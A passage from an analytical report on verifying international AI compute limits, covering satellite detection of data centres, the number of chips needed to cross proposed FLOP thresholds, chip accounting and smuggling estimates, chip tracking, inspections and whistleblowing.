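The sites in Epoch AI's database are good reference samples for other sites of the same kind, but a hidden site would differ from them in several ways. The average site in the database is about 16 times as large as one at the 10 MW boundary. Most of the sites are in the United States, with 14 in Texas, and the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could together hold a lot of capacity.

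China is probably where American inspectors would most want to look, but the database has few examples there. One is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have nearly 80,000. Analysts could study its cooling and power equipment to learn what a Chinese site looks like, but it is eight times the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

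Nobody has a reference sample of computing sites that states have successfully kept secret. A classifier's score on announced data centres therefore measures how well it finds sites that nobody was hiding. Deliberate concealment lowers the probability of detection at every site size. Assuming such concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

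Analysts could run a fairer test with existing data by searching a region without using announcements or permits, recording what they find, and only then comparing the results with utility records. The share of sites they found would estimate the detection probability, and the share of flagged buildings that turned out to be warehouses would indicate how much checking a real search would need.

### Which limits a small site can cross

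Whether 10 MW is small enough depends on what a site of that size can compute. The time to reach a limit is

t = C / (N × s × u)

An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. If a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. In the 8-bit format that most large training runs now use, an H100 is twice as fast, so both times would halve.

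Proposed limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. The table gives the number of chips needed to reach each limit, under the same assumptions.

| Limit | Proposed as | Chips to reach it in 29 days | Chips to reach it in a year |
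|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring threshold | 10 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban or licensing threshold | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |

Only the loosest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, would require a site well above the detectable size to cross it within a year. Such a site would draw about 80 MW, while one with 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years. A violator trying to reach 10²⁵ FLOP quickly would need a site that satellites would have a good chance of finding, but one willing to wait a year could use 800 chips and less than 1 MW. A site the size of a shipping container could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. For the two stricter limits, a search for buildings would therefore find only violators who wanted to finish quickly.

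Some of the proposals also limit a site's speed. Such a limit is easier to check from outside than one on total computation, because a site's power demand indicates how fast it can compute but not how long it has been working on one model. Miotti and colleagues would ban computing clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and Aguirre those above 10²⁰, or 10,000 and 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each. Both bans start at or above the size that satellites can find, but their licensing thresholds, 100 and 1,000 chips, are well below it.

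Two trends are making the problem worse. AI developers are getting the same capabilities from less computation, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time to keep covering the same dangers. Chips are also using less power for the same work. If satellites could still find only sites above 10 MW in late 2028, the largest site likely to escape detection would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400, at Epoch AI's ratios for Omaha. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 13 days instead of 34.

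Scher and Thiergart also warn that several small sites may be able to train one model together. They think verifiers might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, which would draw about 5 MW. Splitting the work gives verifiers more chances to find a site. If each of ten sites has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent, and that one might lead inspectors to the others. If each has a 1 per cent chance, which may be more realistic for 1 MW sites, the chance of finding at least one is under 10 per cent.

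### Counting chips

A verifier can also start with the world's supply of chips and trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten used public estimates from Epoch AI, which put the world total at 20.2 million. They call these chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them.

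A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map of data centres covered only 15 per cent of the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later, it covered about 46 per cent of the capacity in operation. Part of the rise may come from measuring against operating rather than delivered capacity, but analysts have clearly found a great deal of capacity that was missing from the map.

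Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google holding about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent. Customs records, which show where chips went rather than who owns them, suggest that 72 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the world's chips, as long as both accounts were complete.

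Not all of the untraced 4.5 million are suspicious. About 1.1 million belong to buyers in China that Epoch AI has not separated into individual companies. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the rest mostly belong to dozens of smaller cloud providers, along with government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of them and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

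A bound of a million H100-equivalents is weak, because that would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000. One such site is 0.05 per cent of the total, far smaller than the errors in the accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent ranges that span a factor of about two for most of its estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026 that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents counted twice, once for Oracle and once among the smaller owners. That error was as large as the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain missing.

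Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total from 20 million to about 52 million by the end of 2026. The accounts would then have to be more than twice as precise, in percentage terms, to reveal the same missing site.

### Chips that leave the books

Smuggling shows how many chips can escape official records under existing rules. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The low estimate is close to what analysts could document from indictments and press investigations. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity and enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. These chips were not necessarily in secret buildings, and their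 owners broke American export law rather than a treaty.

One sign of the smuggling is a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 H100s, or fewer once the rest of each server is included. Like the global balance for CFC-11, the comparison reveals a gap but not where the missing goods went. It also works only when one of the two governments records the shipment honestly.

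The manufacturers' records are a better place to start, because advanced AI chips come from fewer sources than uranium ore, which comes from many countries. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

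The concentration of chipmaking helps only if someone tracks the chips after they leave the factory. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for its Ascend processors. TSMC knew how many chips it had made and who had ordered them, but not who would use them.

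### Why track chips first

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into chips rather than buildings, and the figures above largely support their reasons. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and several can work together as one. Chips are also closer to what a treaty would regulate, since a building with 10 MW of cooling may hold cryptocurrency machines, while a room full of AI chips can at least train AI.

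Inspectors could start with simple equipment, counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to check that none leave. The sampling formula used for cans of plutonium gives their chance of detecting a loss. If a state declares a million chips and has moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If it has moved only 1,000, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors could therefore detect the removal of enough chips to fill a 1 MW site, which satellites would probably miss.

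Servers could also locate chips by sending them messages and timing the replies. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Delays along the route can make it seem further away but never closer, and timings from several servers narrow the area. This reveals only a general location, which a government may find easier to accept than an inspector with a camera. The method depends on each chip's identification key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips need better protection against tampering first. CNAS regards location checks as a partial remedy for diverted exports.

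Tracking new chips would also make the search for hidden sites a one-time task instead of a permanent one. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would have to find only the chips a state already held when the agreement began. Those chips become a smaller share of the total each year. If the stock grew from 20 to 52 million during 2026, a scheme that began in January would cover about 60 per cent of the stock by December. A scheme that began a year later would have 32 million more untracked chips to locate.

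A limit in FLOP does not loosen as the world's stock of chips grows. A thousand hidden chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days whether they are one in 20,000 of the world's chips or one in 50,000, and random checks of declared chips will never reveal undeclared ones. Chip tracking therefore works better against future violations than against a state that put chips aside before signing.

It also needs far more cooperation than a satellite does, because inspectors must enter data centres and manufacturers must open their records. Legal and commercial obstacles may stop an agreement before any technical limit does, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. They do not consider a covert chip factory a realistic threat today, but say one could become feasible if the limit fell so low that older, simpler chips were enough to cross it.

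### Several independent checks

Most researchers would combine chip tracking with a search for buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification, so that a violator who evades one may still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images, including infrared ones, and public information such as news reports and social media posts to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They would also check declared data centres for hidden rooms of undeclared chips, which a satellite could not reveal because the site's power and cooling would look normal.

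*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative inventions. With serious effort, rules for AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. In one proposed scheme, inspectors would install special-purpose devices in the data centres. These would help determine whether a known site is training a forbidden model, which satellite images leave open, but inspectors would have to find a site before they could install them.

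Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, although they warn that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development. They expect physical access to make up for much of the missing technology, so the outcome would depend on the politics of inspection. An agreement might have to begin with cameras and counting while engineers developed the other methods.

People who work at a site can also reveal it, even if it gives off little heat or looks small in a photograph. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Smaller sites are still less likely to be reported, because fewer people know about them. If each person who knows about a site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone reports it that year is 63 per cent with 100 people and about 10 per cent with ten.

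Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no measure for finding hidden computing capacity. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Because 800 hidden chips could cross that limit in a year, their proposal relies heavily on states declaring all the chips they already have.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many sites both have missed. Suppose satellites find 60 sites and suppliers' records reveal 50, with 30 on both lists. The satellites found 60 per cent of the sites in the records, so they probably found about 60 per cent of all sites, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 80 sites, so neither search found the remaining 20 or so. The estimate assumes that a site missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. But small sites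 have less cooling equipment for a satellite to photograph and place smaller orders with suppliers, so they are more likely to be missing from both lists, and the true number of undiscovered sites would be higher than 20.
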